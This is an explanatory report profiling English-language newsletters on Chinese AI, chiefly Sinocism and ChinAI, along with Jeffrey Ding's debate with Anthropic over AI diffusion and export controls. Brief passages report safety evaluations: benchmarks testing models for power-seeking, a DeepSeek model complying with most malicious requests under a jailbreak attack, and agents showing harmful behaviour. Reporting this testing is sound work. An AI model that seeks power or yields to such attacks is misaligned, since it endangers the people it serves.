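# Newsletter writers who explain Chinese AI in English

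## What these newsletters are, and Bill Bishop's Sinocism

A few English-language newsletters supply much of what readers outside China know about Chinese AI companies, the government's AI policy, and research on making AI safe. Most are published on Substack, an American platform that lets writers email their posts to readers and charge for them. The main ones are Sinocism, by the former media executive Bill Bishop; ChinAI, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding; Interconnected, by the investor Kevin Xu; Recode China AI, by Tony Peng; and AI Safety in China, from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

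The newsletters all share some vocabulary. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. Export controls are the US rules that limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, and they are one reason Chinese companies are short of compute. Many of those companies publish open-weight models (the press usually calls them "open-source"), whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through its developer's service.

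### The language gap

Information about AI passes more easily from the West to China than the other way. Ding wrote in MIT Technology Review in 2019 that most Chinese researchers can read English and that nearly every major Western result appears in Chinese immediately, while the reverse is not true. The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) reproduces the passage. On a McKinsey podcast with Ding as a guest, the presenter Anna Bernasek compared the situation to a one-way mirror. Her colleague Michael Chui remarked that this might seem strange in a field where so much of the work is openly available.

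Much of the Chinese material is public but scattered. A lab may explain its new model in a post on WeChat, the messaging app, and its founder may give his only long interview to a trade publication. A safety rule often first appears as a draft standard, and the Party sets out its political line in speeches and journals. The Safe AI Forum's *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin* adds that the material is hard to follow because several agencies share the regulation of AI and the volume of documents is too great for any one actor to absorb.

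In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) described an argument he often hears about AI safety: America must slow down, it cannot do so unless China does, and China won't. Many of the AI insiders he had spoken to began with "I'm not a China expert, but…" and then defended American strategy by citing China's behaviour.

Machine translation has narrowed the gap. In 2024 ChinAI carried an essay by a professional translator who had found that Google Translate and ChatGPT both mistranslated the phrase "limited evidence" to mean that evidence existed, with some limits. Newer models do better, and Bishop now publishes translations made by Claude. But some words are hard to translate because they have several meanings. Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo, two specialists in Chinese technology policy, spent part of a July 2026 episode of the Sinica Podcast on *ānquán*, which means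 both "safety" and "security". An official sentence about AI *ānquán* may concern models that escape control, hackers, or political stability, and translating it into English requires choosing one. Even with a perfect translation tool, readers would still need to know which documents to open, and choosing those documents is a large part of what these writers sell.

Readers can expect too much of these newsletters. Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* looks back on warnings about a related subject, China's industrial policy, and attributes other countries' weak response to politics and competing priorities. "The translations existed," Rhodium's analysts write, and senior officials had heard the warnings.

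### Who does what, and who pays

Ding mostly translates Chinese articles into English and comments on them. Bishop follows policy daily through official statements and state media. Xu and Peng, who came from the technology industry, analyse companies and their models. Concordia AI tracks safety research and regulation.

The newsletters are also funded differently. Bishop lives on subscriptions. Ding asks for tips, under what ChinAI describes as a "Guardian/Wikipedia-style tipping model", in which everybody gets the same text and those who can afford it pay. Xu has the backing of an investment firm, and Concordia AI, which produces its own newsletter, is an organisation with its own staff and aims. The funding probably affects the writing, since a writer with subscribers has to be useful to them several times a week, while an organisation can work more slowly but has a cause to advance.

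Several other newsletters cover the same ground. ChinaTalk, which Jordan Schneider founded and edits, has several writers and a podcast, and regularly covers chips and war as well as AI. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings who has testified before the House Select Committee on China, writes High Capacity, on technology and industrial policy. Afra Wang writes Concurrent, and the notes to the Sinica Podcast's *Constructive Strategic Stability* call her one of the most thoughtful writers on Chinese technological development. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and the language of propaganda, publishes Lingua Sinica. Alex Colville, who used to cover AI for that group, launched *AI Under Heaven* at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) in July 2026 to follow how China uses AI in its strategy at home and abroad. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit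 that promotes international cooperation on extreme AI risks, publishes the fortnightly China AI Bulletin.

Kevin Xu's newsletter, Interconnected, has nearly the same name as Nathan Lambert's Interconnects. Lambert is an American AI researcher who writes about how models are built and also comments on Chinese open-weight models, so it is easy to attribute a quotation from one newsletter to the other.

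### Bill Bishop and Sinocism

Bishop first worked in China in 1989, when he was a student there and CBS News hired him to help cover the protests in Tiananmen Square. According to a profile by Substack, he then took a master's degree in China studies at Johns Hopkins, co-founded the financial news site MarketWatch in 1997 and moved to Beijing in 2005 to start a games studio, which closed in 2009. He then began a blog, as a side project, about stories on the Chinese internet that English-language media were missing. The Chinese government blocked it after a few months, and he turned it into an email newsletter. Sinocism dates from 2011. Bishop also wrote a China column for the *New York Times* in 2012 and 2013, according to the 21st Century China Center's *Bill Bishop*, and he has lived in Washington since 2015.

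The newsletter was free for its first six years, and donations did not sustain it, though they once brought in $100,000 in a year. The Beijinger's *Sinocism Publishes Last Daily Edition, Moves to Weekly Format* reports that one appeal, made when Sinocism had about 14,000 readers, drew offers of money from three percent of those who had never given, even though closure was imminent. Bishop said six percent would have kept the daily edition going. In 2017 he became the first publisher on Substack, then a new company, and brought a list of more than 30,000 subscribers with him. He charged $11 a month, and readers told him it was too cheap.

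Sinocism now costs $20 a month or $218 a year for four issues a week. In *Get smarter about China*, Bishop puts his readership at nearly 400,000, which must include people who see only the free posts. He does not publish the number who pay, but an older interview with Press Gazette allows a rough estimate. Sinocism then had more than 90,000 subscribers, a "single-digit percentage" of whom paid $168 a year, and Bishop put his annual revenue at less than a million dollars. At full price, that revenue would come from fewer than 6,000 paying readers.

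Bishop says Sinocism's few thousand subscribers include diplomats, policymakers, investors, executives and journalists. The *New Yorker* writer Evan Osnos compared the newsletter to the president's daily intelligence brief. In July 2021, a magazine published by Xinhua, China's state news agency, described it as daily required reading for Western elites who follow China. Subscribers also get Sharp China, a weekly podcast that Bishop presents with Andrew Sharp.

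Subscriptions are the newsletter's only revenue, so advertisers have no influence over it. Distance from Beijing also protects it, and Bishop told Press Gazette that he would not be writing it if he still lived there. Living elsewhere limits his access, though he thinks people inside China have lost access too. In a *New Yorker* interview excerpted in *DeepSeek distilling Open AI?* (Bishop, 2026), he said that under Xi Jinping the flow of information has been "massively constricted by design", internally as well as externally.

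### An issue at work

The issue of 16 July 2026, *WAIC; Another order for AI; Kimi's new model* (Bishop, 2026), is typical of his method. It began with three items on AI, as the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) was about to open in Shanghai.

The first item is a plain report that Xi hosted a banquet and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed an agreement with representatives of 29 countries to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. The second is a translated post from an account run by the state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), with the Chinese beneath each English paragraph. Its writers complain that a few countries and firms hold the core technology and keep everyone else dependent through closed models and restricted compute. "What China wants to explore is another order," they write, by which they mean an open-source ecosystem that all countries build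 together. The third item covers that day's release of Kimi K3, a very large model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot. The next items cover household consumption, a diplomatic appointment in Australia and medical advice for the hot season.

Read together, the three AI items look like one policy: a new international body, a doctrine to justify it and a product to prove that China can deliver. Bishop leaves readers to infer most of this and explicitly links only the product to the politics. He wrote that Moonshot had obviously timed the release for the eve of the conference, and "I will assume they coordinated it with the relevant organs." He labels the coordination an assumption and offers no evidence for it. A company hardly needs instructions to launch its flagship in the week when the whole industry is watching Shanghai.

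The method is good at showing what Beijing wants people to hear but weaker at showing what Beijing is committing to, at least in the part that non-subscribers can read. Xi's speech the next day endorsed "open source and openness", and the *Wall Street Journal* took him to mean open-weight models. Colville at ASPI traced the phrase, a four-character slogan in Chinese, to a 2017 policy document and found that it covers sharing almost any research or technology, including chip designs. He reads it as leaving Xi room to withhold the most advanced models if necessary. Kimi K3 was not yet downloadable when Bishop cited it as an example of open-source AI, though Moonshot had promised to release the weights later.

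Bishop also regularly compares official texts. *US-China summit outcomes; Constructive relationship of strategic stability* (Bishop, 2026) compares the White House fact sheet on Donald Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing with the Chinese account. Bishop found that the Chinese side had left out the points on Iran and North Korea, and that the Americans had added the words "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity" to a formula he considered a big win for Xi. Claude made the comparison chart. Sinocism also publishes full bilingual texts of official reports, including Zou Wei's *Li Qiang Stresses During Beijing Inspection*, with the credit "Translated by Claude, edited by Sinocism.com".

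### What Bishop has said about AI

His clearest public views are about chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open-weight model, and American technology shares fell sharply. In *DeepSeek deep sixes US tech stocks; Wang Yi-Rubio call*, Bishop (2025) wrote that the reaction "looks overblown". He credited DeepSeek's engineers with real innovations, doubted the widely repeated cost figure of $6 million, and pointed out that DeepSeek's founder had just told Premier Li Qiang that the export controls were still a bottleneck. He called the decision to publish the model "brilliant". He also guessed that the US government might respond by banning sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia was still allowed to sell to China. The government did so that April and reversed the decision in July.

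By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging purchases. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In *No Nvidia H20 China sales; AI chip capacity*, Bishop (2025) thought this plan was a fantasy. Chinese companies might well want Nvidia's chips, but "Party and security forces matter more than market forces or corporate preferences", and Xi had told the Politburo in April that China must build its own hardware and software. Unusually for a commentator, Bishop said he would be proved wrong if Washington approved a modified version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip and Chinese firms bought it in bulk.

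Something close to that test began in December 2025, when the Trump administration opened the way for sales of another Nvidia chip, the H200, which is older than Blackwell but much more powerful than the H20. CSIS's *Export Controls* describes a system of case-by-case licences. In May 2026 a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* still saw two camps in China, leading AI firms that were eager for the chips and security officials who were suspicious of them, and expected the volume of shipments to show which camp was gaining. Bishop was right that the security camp has real influence, but it was still unclear whether it had more than the companies.

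Bishop does not oppose the export controls. When the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China's largest chipmaker, he called it a slap on the wrist and wrote that executives should be going to jail. He thinks the controls deserve an honest debate, but that anyone who declares them a failure without mentioning the cheating and the loopholes that industry lobbied for "is not worth listening to". In the same issue, he treated OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models as an "open secret".

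The free parts of Sinocism contain little about AI safety. Most issues break off at a paywall after the first few items, and the podcast on DeepSeek, *Happy Lunar New Year and A Few Thoughts on DeepSeek*, stops for non-subscribers after ten minutes. The title of the May summit issue includes "Li and Ding on AI" (presumably the premier and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, not Jeffrey Ding), but only subscribers can read the item. In *Xi to speak at WAIC*, Bishop (2026) noted that Xi's appearance was an upgrade for the conference and used a Xinhua commentary to predict talk of global governance and of sharing AI's benefits. After the speech, a contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* found Xi's explicit mention of "loss of control" more interesting. A reader without a subscription can hardly tell what Bishop thinks of that risk.

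### How one slide travelled

These writers also read one another and pass on what they find. Xinhua reported in *Chinese premier stresses deep integration of sci-tech, industrial innovation* (2024) that Premier Li visited the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, on 13 March 2024. CCTV's report included a shot of a presentation. The next day, in *Li Qiang inspects Autonomous driving, chips and AI in Beijing; Consumption stimulus*, Bishop (2024) pointed out a slide whose title he translated as "The path of domestic large-scale models faces many fundamental theoretical and technical challenges". Xu explained the slide's three points in a social media thread. Ding then recommended the thread in issue 258 of ChinAI and credited Bishop with spotting the slide first.

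The South China Morning Post reported the contents:

- Most Chinese language models were built on Llama, the open-weight family from the American company Meta, which amounted to "a serious lack of self-sufficiency".
- China had dozens of home-made chips from incompatible families, and this made the training of models with 100 billion parameters "very unstable".
- Chinese models had to produce good, factual content while also taking account of ideology and emotions.

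Reports attributed the slide to different sources as the story spread. CCTV had named nobody. The South China Morning Post noticed the logo of Zhipu AI, a start-up with ties to the academy, and the company confirmed that it had been present. Ding attributed the slide to the academy, and so did the general press. Mendoza (2024), at the news site Semafor, wrote that the academy's researchers had warned the premier that China was falling behind, and Nover's *China worries about falling behind on AI* gave the same account. The difference matters because Zhipu said it had already built a model of 100 billion parameters, so it had something to gain from telling the premier how heavily its rivals relied on Meta. The lines that the newspaper quoted from the slides don't compare China with the United States, so the claim that China was falling behind may have been the journalists' own interpretation.

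The slide also describes early 2024, though people still cite it as if it were current. Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation* describes a January 2026 panel on CCTV's finance channel about why Chinese models were becoming a global foundation for AI, which is nearly the reverse of the complaint about Llama. Six months later, Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, 28 times the size described on the slide as unstable to train on domestic chips. The complaint about hardware is less dated. In February 2026 Bishop was still sharing a report from the Chinese business magazine Caixin in which an industry source described manufacturers stacking hundreds of weaker chips together to make up for the ones they could not buy or make.

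## Jeffrey Ding's translations and his case that AI spreads slowly

In most issues of his newsletter ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding translates something that Chinese writers produced for Chinese readers, such as a trade journalist's investigation, a lecture or a technical report. ChinAI carries less official news than Sinocism. Ding argues that a country gains more power by spreading a new technology through its economy than by inventing it first, and that the spreading takes decades. Much of what he thinks about AI, China and American policy follows from this theory.

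### From Oxford to ChinAI

Ding was born in Shanghai and moved to Iowa City at three, when his parents came to the University of Iowa for graduate school. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, he recalled keeping up his Chinese in three-hour weekend classes. He also studied at the University of Iowa, then went to Oxford as a Rhodes scholar. The Centre for the Governance of AI, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was looking for interns and preferred people who knew Chinese.

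While researching a report there, he came across a 500-page book on China's AI strategy. The technology company Tencent had written it with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that also tests AI models. Few Western analysts had looked at such texts, so he translated chapters and emailed them to about ten friends. The emails became ChinAI in 2018. Ding later held fellowships at Stanford and is now an assistant professor at George Washington University.

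The newsletter's readership has grown steadily. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported more than 4,000 subscribers in June 2019. Ding reported about 8,500 in early 2021, and a figure of more than 12,000 was listed in the commission's 2023 biography of him. Two undated biographies list more than 14,000 (ChinaFile) and more than 17,000 (Ding's own website). All of these figures are far below the nearly 400,000 readers that Bishop reports.

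A typical issue introduces one Chinese text, lists what Ding found interesting in it, links to a full translation and recommends four other things to read. Every couple of months he lets readers choose what to translate next. In *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, Ding previewed ten recent Chinese articles, explained who runs each outlet, and asked for votes. Paying readers get no extra text for their tip, but their votes count for more. In January 2026 readers picked a CAICT white paper, though Ding was hoping for an article called "The People who Resist AI".

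His choice of sources leads him to subjects that a newsletter about policy or famous companies would miss, including one of his favourites, which he calls "unsexy AI". He once translated an article about using computer vision to inspect knives on a production line. According to the article, leading Chinese manufacturers had a defect rate of about 1 percent, against 0.2 or 0.3 percent for similar products in Germany, South Korea or Switzerland. Ding thinks such improvements matter as much as facial recognition, because they are how a technology raises productivity across a whole economy.

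### The argument about diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy or an army after its invention. It matters most for a general-purpose technology, one that changes many industries but needs wide reorganisation before it brings large gains. Ding's usual example is electricity. At first, factory owners replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. Later they installed a motor for each group of machines, and eventually one for each machine. Only then could they rearrange the factory around the work instead of the shafts, and workers had to learn new skills to run it. The large gains in American productivity came in the 1920s, decades after the electric motor was invented.

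Ding's book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), applies this to international politics. According to Ding's summary, it covers how Britain rose in the first industrial revolution, how America and Germany overtook it in the second, and how Japan challenged America in computing and electronics. Japan never fully overtook the United States in productivity, which Ding attributes to American firms adopting computers across both manufacturing and services.

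A country can be good at inventing and poor at spreading what it invents. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024), defines a "diffusion deficit" as strong innovation and weak diffusion in a rising power, and a "diffusion surplus" as the reverse. ChinaTalk's *Jeff Ding on US vs China AI and Lessons* quotes these definitions. A rising power with a deficit is less likely to keep rising than its patents and papers suggest. The Soviet Union had a deficit, and Ding thinks outsiders overrated Soviet science because they counted breakthroughs.

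Ding has made this argument in Washington three times. CSET's *Supporting U.S. Strategic Competitiveness in AI* summarises his testimony to the US-China commission in June 2019. He stressed America's advantage in foundational AI but also China's comparative success in adopting some business applications. In February 2023 he told the same commission that the United States could expect to keep its lead even if Washington changed nothing. "Sometimes the status quo is a defensible policy option," he said, according to South China Morning Post's *China's unequal education system holding back its economy despite ambitions*.

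Ding gave the fullest version of his case that September in testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023). He advised senators to keep calm about China, revive an office that once assessed technology for Congress, and spend money on diffusion, for example through community colleges and centres that help small firms adopt AI. He also rejected the claim that regulating AI at home would let China race ahead. He said his theory concerned long-run economic growth and had "less bearing" on other matters, including military power, where counting breakthroughs might be the right approach.

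### What the numbers measure

To compare innovation with diffusion, Ding took the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries by a United Nations agency, and sorted them into two groups. For example, he counted the quality of a country's top three universities as innovation and the strength of links between universities and businesses as diffusion. He then averaged each country's rank within each group, so a lower number is better.

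| | Average rank on innovation | Average rank on diffusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |

China ranks almost level with the United States on innovation but twenty places below it on diffusion. The United States also ranks lower on diffusion than on innovation, so by this measure it has a milder form of the same problem. The result also depends on how Ding grouped the indicators.

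Cloud computing is his most concrete example. Most firms do not own the chips that AI needs and have to rent them, so a firm that uses no cloud services will find AI harder to adopt. In 2018 more than 85 percent of American firms used the cloud, more than double the Chinese rate. If both countries had equally good models and every firm on the cloud used them, the models would reach about 85 percent of American firms and about 40 percent of Chinese firms. Each Chinese firm using them would have to gain twice as much for the overall effect to be the same. China can therefore have cloud giants such as Alibaba and still lag in adopting AI.

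China also trailed the United States on Ding's other measures. It ranked 83rd in the world on an index of access to and use of digital technology, 67 places below the United States. Only 29 Chinese universities employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 American universities.

All these numbers predate ChatGPT. The digital index is from 2017, and the newest numbers, on universities, are from 2020 and 2021. In May 2026 Ding still said that China's cloud adoption rate was half the American one, but he didn't say what year the data came from or give a figure for the use of AI itself. Cloud adoption may also be a worse guide to AI use than it was, because employees can now use a chatbot on a phone even if their employer rents no servers.

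He does have newer evidence of another kind. In early 2025 many articles described Chinese hospitals, local governments and the military rushing to adopt DeepSeek's model, much of it through an "all-in-one machine", a server sold with the model already installed. In *China's Compute Year in Review*, Ding translated a report by the Chinese technology site Leiphone on what happened next. Some machines ran only smaller, weaker versions of the model. Buyers often wanted the publicity, and many companies gave up when they learned they lacked the skills to maintain the system. The boom lasted about four months, and the people who counted announcements missed the failure. This is one product in one year, but it is the sort of failure that Ding's theory predicts.

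The Chinese government seems to agree with Ding that spreading AI through the economy matters. Kyle Chan testified to a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aimed to put AI to work in factories, hospitals, schools and government, through a programme called AI Plus, rather than to reach human-level AI. If the programme succeeds, the diffusion deficit Ding describes will shrink. Sinica asked Ding about that possibility in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*

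Ding's record is weaker on the models themselves. In 2023 he told the Senate, quoting an article he had written with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao, that China was "years, not months" behind in large language models. By the spring of 2026 Chan put the gap at several months or more, and so did Anthropic, which had no reason to understate it.

### The quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic's *2028*, a paper on competition with China published on 14 May 2026, starts from the claim that AI will soon be powerful enough to change the balance of power between countries and to automate repression, which until now has needed many human enforcers. Anthropic argues that whoever builds the best systems will shape the rules for them, and it wants democracies to build them.

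The rest of the argument is about compute. More compute produces better models, which help build their successors, so an early lead grows. The United States and its allies have far more compute than China. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic thinks Chinese labs stay close because they smuggle in American chips, rent them in foreign data centres, and train on the outputs of American models (distillation). If Washington stopped all this, America could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In the first of the paper's two scenarios, Washington does so and democracies set the rules. In the second, it does not, and China catches up, adopts AI faster and spreads its technology through the developing world.

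The paper is more nuanced than that summary. Anthropic rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and counts domestic adoption as one of four fronts on which the countries compete. It also concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster.

Ding replied twelve days later with *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (Ding, 2026), which compared the paper to religious dogma and listed seven assumptions that he thought it had not justified. He has gone to church since childhood, identified as an evangelical Christian early in his university years, and now attends a Lutheran church almost every week.

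In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic later wrote that it expected such systems "to have arrived" by 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and says that human-level AI has been two years away the whole time. He compares it to a basketball prospect who was "always two years away from being two years away". The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, since arrival by 2028 is consistent with Amodei's earlier dates.

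It also leaves out how fast the models have improved. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR measured software tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and tracked the length at which models succeed 50% of the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about an hour by March 2025. Forecasters may still have the date wrong, but what they are forecasting has come much closer since Ding started counting.

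Anthropic wrote that a government could put a new military capability into the field "in weeks, not years". Ding disputes this with historical evidence. In his book, he found long delays in the spread of more than ten general-purpose technologies. In his research on electricity, he found that it changed armies over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than striking new weapons. He also cites OpenAI's account of building a software product in which people wrote none of the code. The three engineers had to redesign their jobs around instructing and monitoring AI agents, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". Ding argues that if three people at a leading lab needed that much adjustment, an entire economy will need far more.

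A reader who admired the book objected in the comments that Ding barely considered recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Ding gives it one sentence, then answers it with the experience of OpenAI's engineers, which he treats as an early example of "AI building AI". The example supports his view that people reorganise their work slowly, but it doesn't show how fast AI might improve itself, because writing a software product is a different job from inventing better models.

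METR's numbers do not refute Ding's main claim, because they measure what AI can do rather than how quickly it spreads. Electric motors worked well long before factories made good use of them, and a better motor in 1890 would not have rearranged the shop floor. Refuting Ding's claim about AI would take evidence that firms are reorganising quickly, or that productivity is rising quickly, across many industries. Unlike a motor, though, an AI agent may be able to make some of the changes a company needs, such as rewriting its software, cleaning up its records and training its staff. If agents can do much of this work, past delays are a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread. OpenAI's Fridays are evidence that in early 2026 agents could not do all of it.

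Ding's case is harder to make for military uses. He told the Senate that an army may field a new system long before all its units adopt it, and Anthropic's sentence was about fielding. Some uses also need very little diffusion. A small team at a spy agency could use a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software flaws on its own. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026, and with its help the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic warned that if a Chinese lab had built Mythos first, the Communist Party would have had first access. Ding grants this "some validity", but notes that China's rule on reporting software flaws is vague about whom it covers, and doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

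Ding agrees that AI surveillance is a real worry, and ChinAI has covered it since 2018. But he does not accept that a China close behind in AI would entrench repression around the world. He thinks this repeats, in reverse, the mistake of believing that the internet would spread democracy. He also doubts that there are separate American and Chinese systems to choose between, since the American search company Perplexity lets its subscribers use one of Moonshot's Kimi models. Anthropic calls its two scenarios hypothetical, but its policy advice depends on there being little between them. The paper leaves out a world in which China has good models but uses them unevenly, which is the most likely outcome on Ding's evidence.

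Both sides have a stake in the debate. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with cheap Chinese ones, and the measures it recommends would hold back its rivals. Ding earns little from ChinAI, but he has a book to defend. He suggests that the paper drew so little criticism because many of the people best qualified to criticize it now work for Anthropic or hope to.

### Safety tests, large leads and chip controls

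ChinAI is also useful for following how China tests its models. In April 2024, CAICT launched a safety benchmark that tested, among other things, whether a model seeks power or is hostile to humanity. In mid-2025, Ding checked on three Chinese benchmarks in an issue titled *Abandoned?* and found that only CAICT's was still updated regularly. He thought its scope had shrunk to little more than hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. In *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Ding (2026) wrote that he had been wrong because he had missed a detailed set of tests on models that write code.

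Those tests, released in July 2025, covered 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low, and one as "controllable", the best grade. It did not identify the models in most of its results. It also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to coax it. Separately, researchers at Peking University found that a harmless phrase about paths in a tree could make DeepSeek's R1 reason endlessly.

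The tests have since widened. In its newsletter, AI Safety in China, Concordia AI called CAICT's February 2026 update the most comprehensive overhaul so far and noted that it added the risks of frontier models. The results for the second quarter of 2026 covered AI agents. Ding's summary was that what the agents wrote was mostly under control, but that they showed high rates of harmful behaviour in other areas. He translates *ānquán* in the tests' name as "safety/security", which avoids choosing a single meaning.

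The white paper Ding's readers voted for in January shows that Chinese officials follow foreign research closely. In *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding pointed out that the paper, written partly by people from the Ministry of Public Security, cites German work on bypassing models' safeguards and lists failures of "value alignment" among the unknown risks. The next issue of the *ChinAI Newsletter* covered the safety commitments Chinese companies have made as an industry.

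Anthropic is more critical of the same labs. It says that only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety results as of the previous year, and that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common attack, compared with 8 percent for American models. Ding's material does not contradict this, because a state body can test models thoroughly while the public learns little about any one of them.

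Ding and Anthropic disagree about the remedy. Anthropic believes that a large American lead would make AI safer, because labs in a close race skip precautions. Ding is "not convinced", and cites *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that models such a race. In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each has a certain level of ability and decides how much care to take. Taking more care slows a team down, but makes its AI less likely to cause a disaster if it wins. The more the teams dislike the idea of a rival winning, the less care they take.

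The sentence Ding quotes is about adding teams when each knows only its own ability. Adding teams makes disaster more likely if ability matters little in the race, and less likely if it matters a lot. The sentence is not about the size of the lead, and there the model supports Anthropic's argument. Suppose two teams can see each other's ability, care runs from 0 to 1, and one extra point of ability makes up for one point of care. The leader's care then equals its lead divided by the strength of the rivalry, up to a maximum of 1, so halving a small lead halves the leader's care.

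But the model describes one team's lead over other teams, whereas Anthropic wants a country to lead. In Anthropic's own favourable scenario, several American labs share the frontier. Those labs could be two years ahead of China but only weeks apart, and so still have the same reasons to hurry.

Ding's case against tighter export controls rests on his view that AI will spread slowly. Slowing China down now is very valuable if AI will transform the economy within two years, but if that takes ten years or more, China has time to build its own chip industry and supply chains that later controls cannot affect. He adds that tighter controls would undermine cooperation on safety, especially if governments come to rely on chips that provide proof of how they are being used. He does not explain why, but a country cut off from American chips would have none to inspect and less reason to cooperate.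 He accepts that the controls may be justified despite this harm, but asks their supporters to acknowledge it.

In reply to the first point, Anthropic says that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began and is still far behind. Some evidence for Ding's worry appeared in the summer of 2026. He warned readers that reports of DeepSeek and Zhipu training their latest models entirely on Chinese chips were false, but the delivery company Meituan had trained a model with more than a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips.

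## Kevin Xu and Tony Peng, who came from the technology industry

Kevin Xu and Tony Peng mostly write about widely followed companies, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, whereas Ding looks for texts that the rest of the world has missed. Xu and Peng both know the industry from working in it. Xu built the overseas business of a Chinese software start-up before he became an investor. Peng reported on AI and then ran global communications for Baidu, the Chinese search company.

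### Two careers and a portfolio

Xu moved from China to Canada as a child and went to high school in California. As he recounts in Interconnected's *Re-Introduction*, he worked on Barack Obama's first presidential campaign and then handled press for the Commerce Department and the White House. He studied law and computer science at Stanford and joined PingCAP, a Chinese database company, to expand it abroad. He began his newsletter in February 2020 and later led international expansion at GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code. He now runs a hedge fund, Interconnected Capital, from Nashville.

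His time in politics helps him understand Washington, and he says it also made his writing "pointed and aggressive". His years in software gave him the habit of trying things himself and made him impatient with commentators who have never built anything.

Xu's fund, Interconnected Capital, gives him a financial interest in much of what he covers. He discloses the fund's positions in letters to investors, including the *2025 Annual Letter* and the *H1 2026 Performance Update*.

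| Company | What it sells | 31 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | AI computing for rent | Shares | Shares |
| Intel | Processors | Shares | Shares |
| Ciena | Network equipment | Shares | Shares |
| UiPath | Office automation software | Shares | None |
| WeRide | Self-driving vehicles | Shares | None |
| Applied Materials | Chipmaking machines | None | Shares and put options |
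| Ouster | Laser sensors | None | Shares |
| Arm | Chip designs | None | Put options |

Xu uses put options, which gain value when a share price falls, as insurance. WeRide is the only Chinese company in the table. Applied Materials is the toolmaker that Bishop thought got off lightly for its illegal exports to China. Its sales depend partly on how strict export controls are.

Xu does not invest in the companies that make AI models, because he finds that part of the market too confusing. But Nebius, one of his two largest holdings in 2025, rents out servers that customers use to run open-weight models, so it gains when those models do well. Interconnected's *Archive* lists six posts with Nebius in the title between February 2025 and February 2026. In his July 2026 letter, Xu predicted that AI would come to resemble the phone market, with a few very profitable closed models in Apple's position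 and a long tail of open ones in Android's. He called this outcome, which would benefit Nebius, desirable and said he would "vocally advocate for" it.

He treats the control of AI agents mainly as a business opportunity. In the 2025 letter he argued that nobody can verify everything an agent does, so companies will need fixed, auditable rules for agents. He had bought a small stake in UiPath based on that idea.

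Peng discloses less. On the page for his newsletter, *Recode China AI*, in the directory Reletter, he calls himself "ex-Baidu Global Head of Comms and a former AI reporter" and does not name a current employer. The newsletter is weekly and had reached 187 issues by about March 2026. His posts that winter covered new models from Zhipu and Alibaba, expectations for DeepSeek's V4, and the resignation of the head of Alibaba's Qwen team. Another described growing anxiety about AI in China, a country usually thought of as optimistic. Peng cited a KPMG survey in which 69 percent of people in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.

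As a former head of communications, Peng knows how a Chinese company prepares news for foreigners. He may also keep some loyalty to Baidu, which competes with most of the companies he writes about. His choice of subjects shows no obvious sign of that loyalty, since his most-liked posts of early 2025 were about Baidu's rivals.

The *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times* have cited Xu, according to ChinaFile. Likes on Substack are only a rough measure of readership. On Xu's *Cloud Industry* page, one free post had 323 likes, while several paid posts from the same months had fewer than ten. Peng's posts that winter had between 5 and 30.

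### What readers could know before the DeepSeek crash

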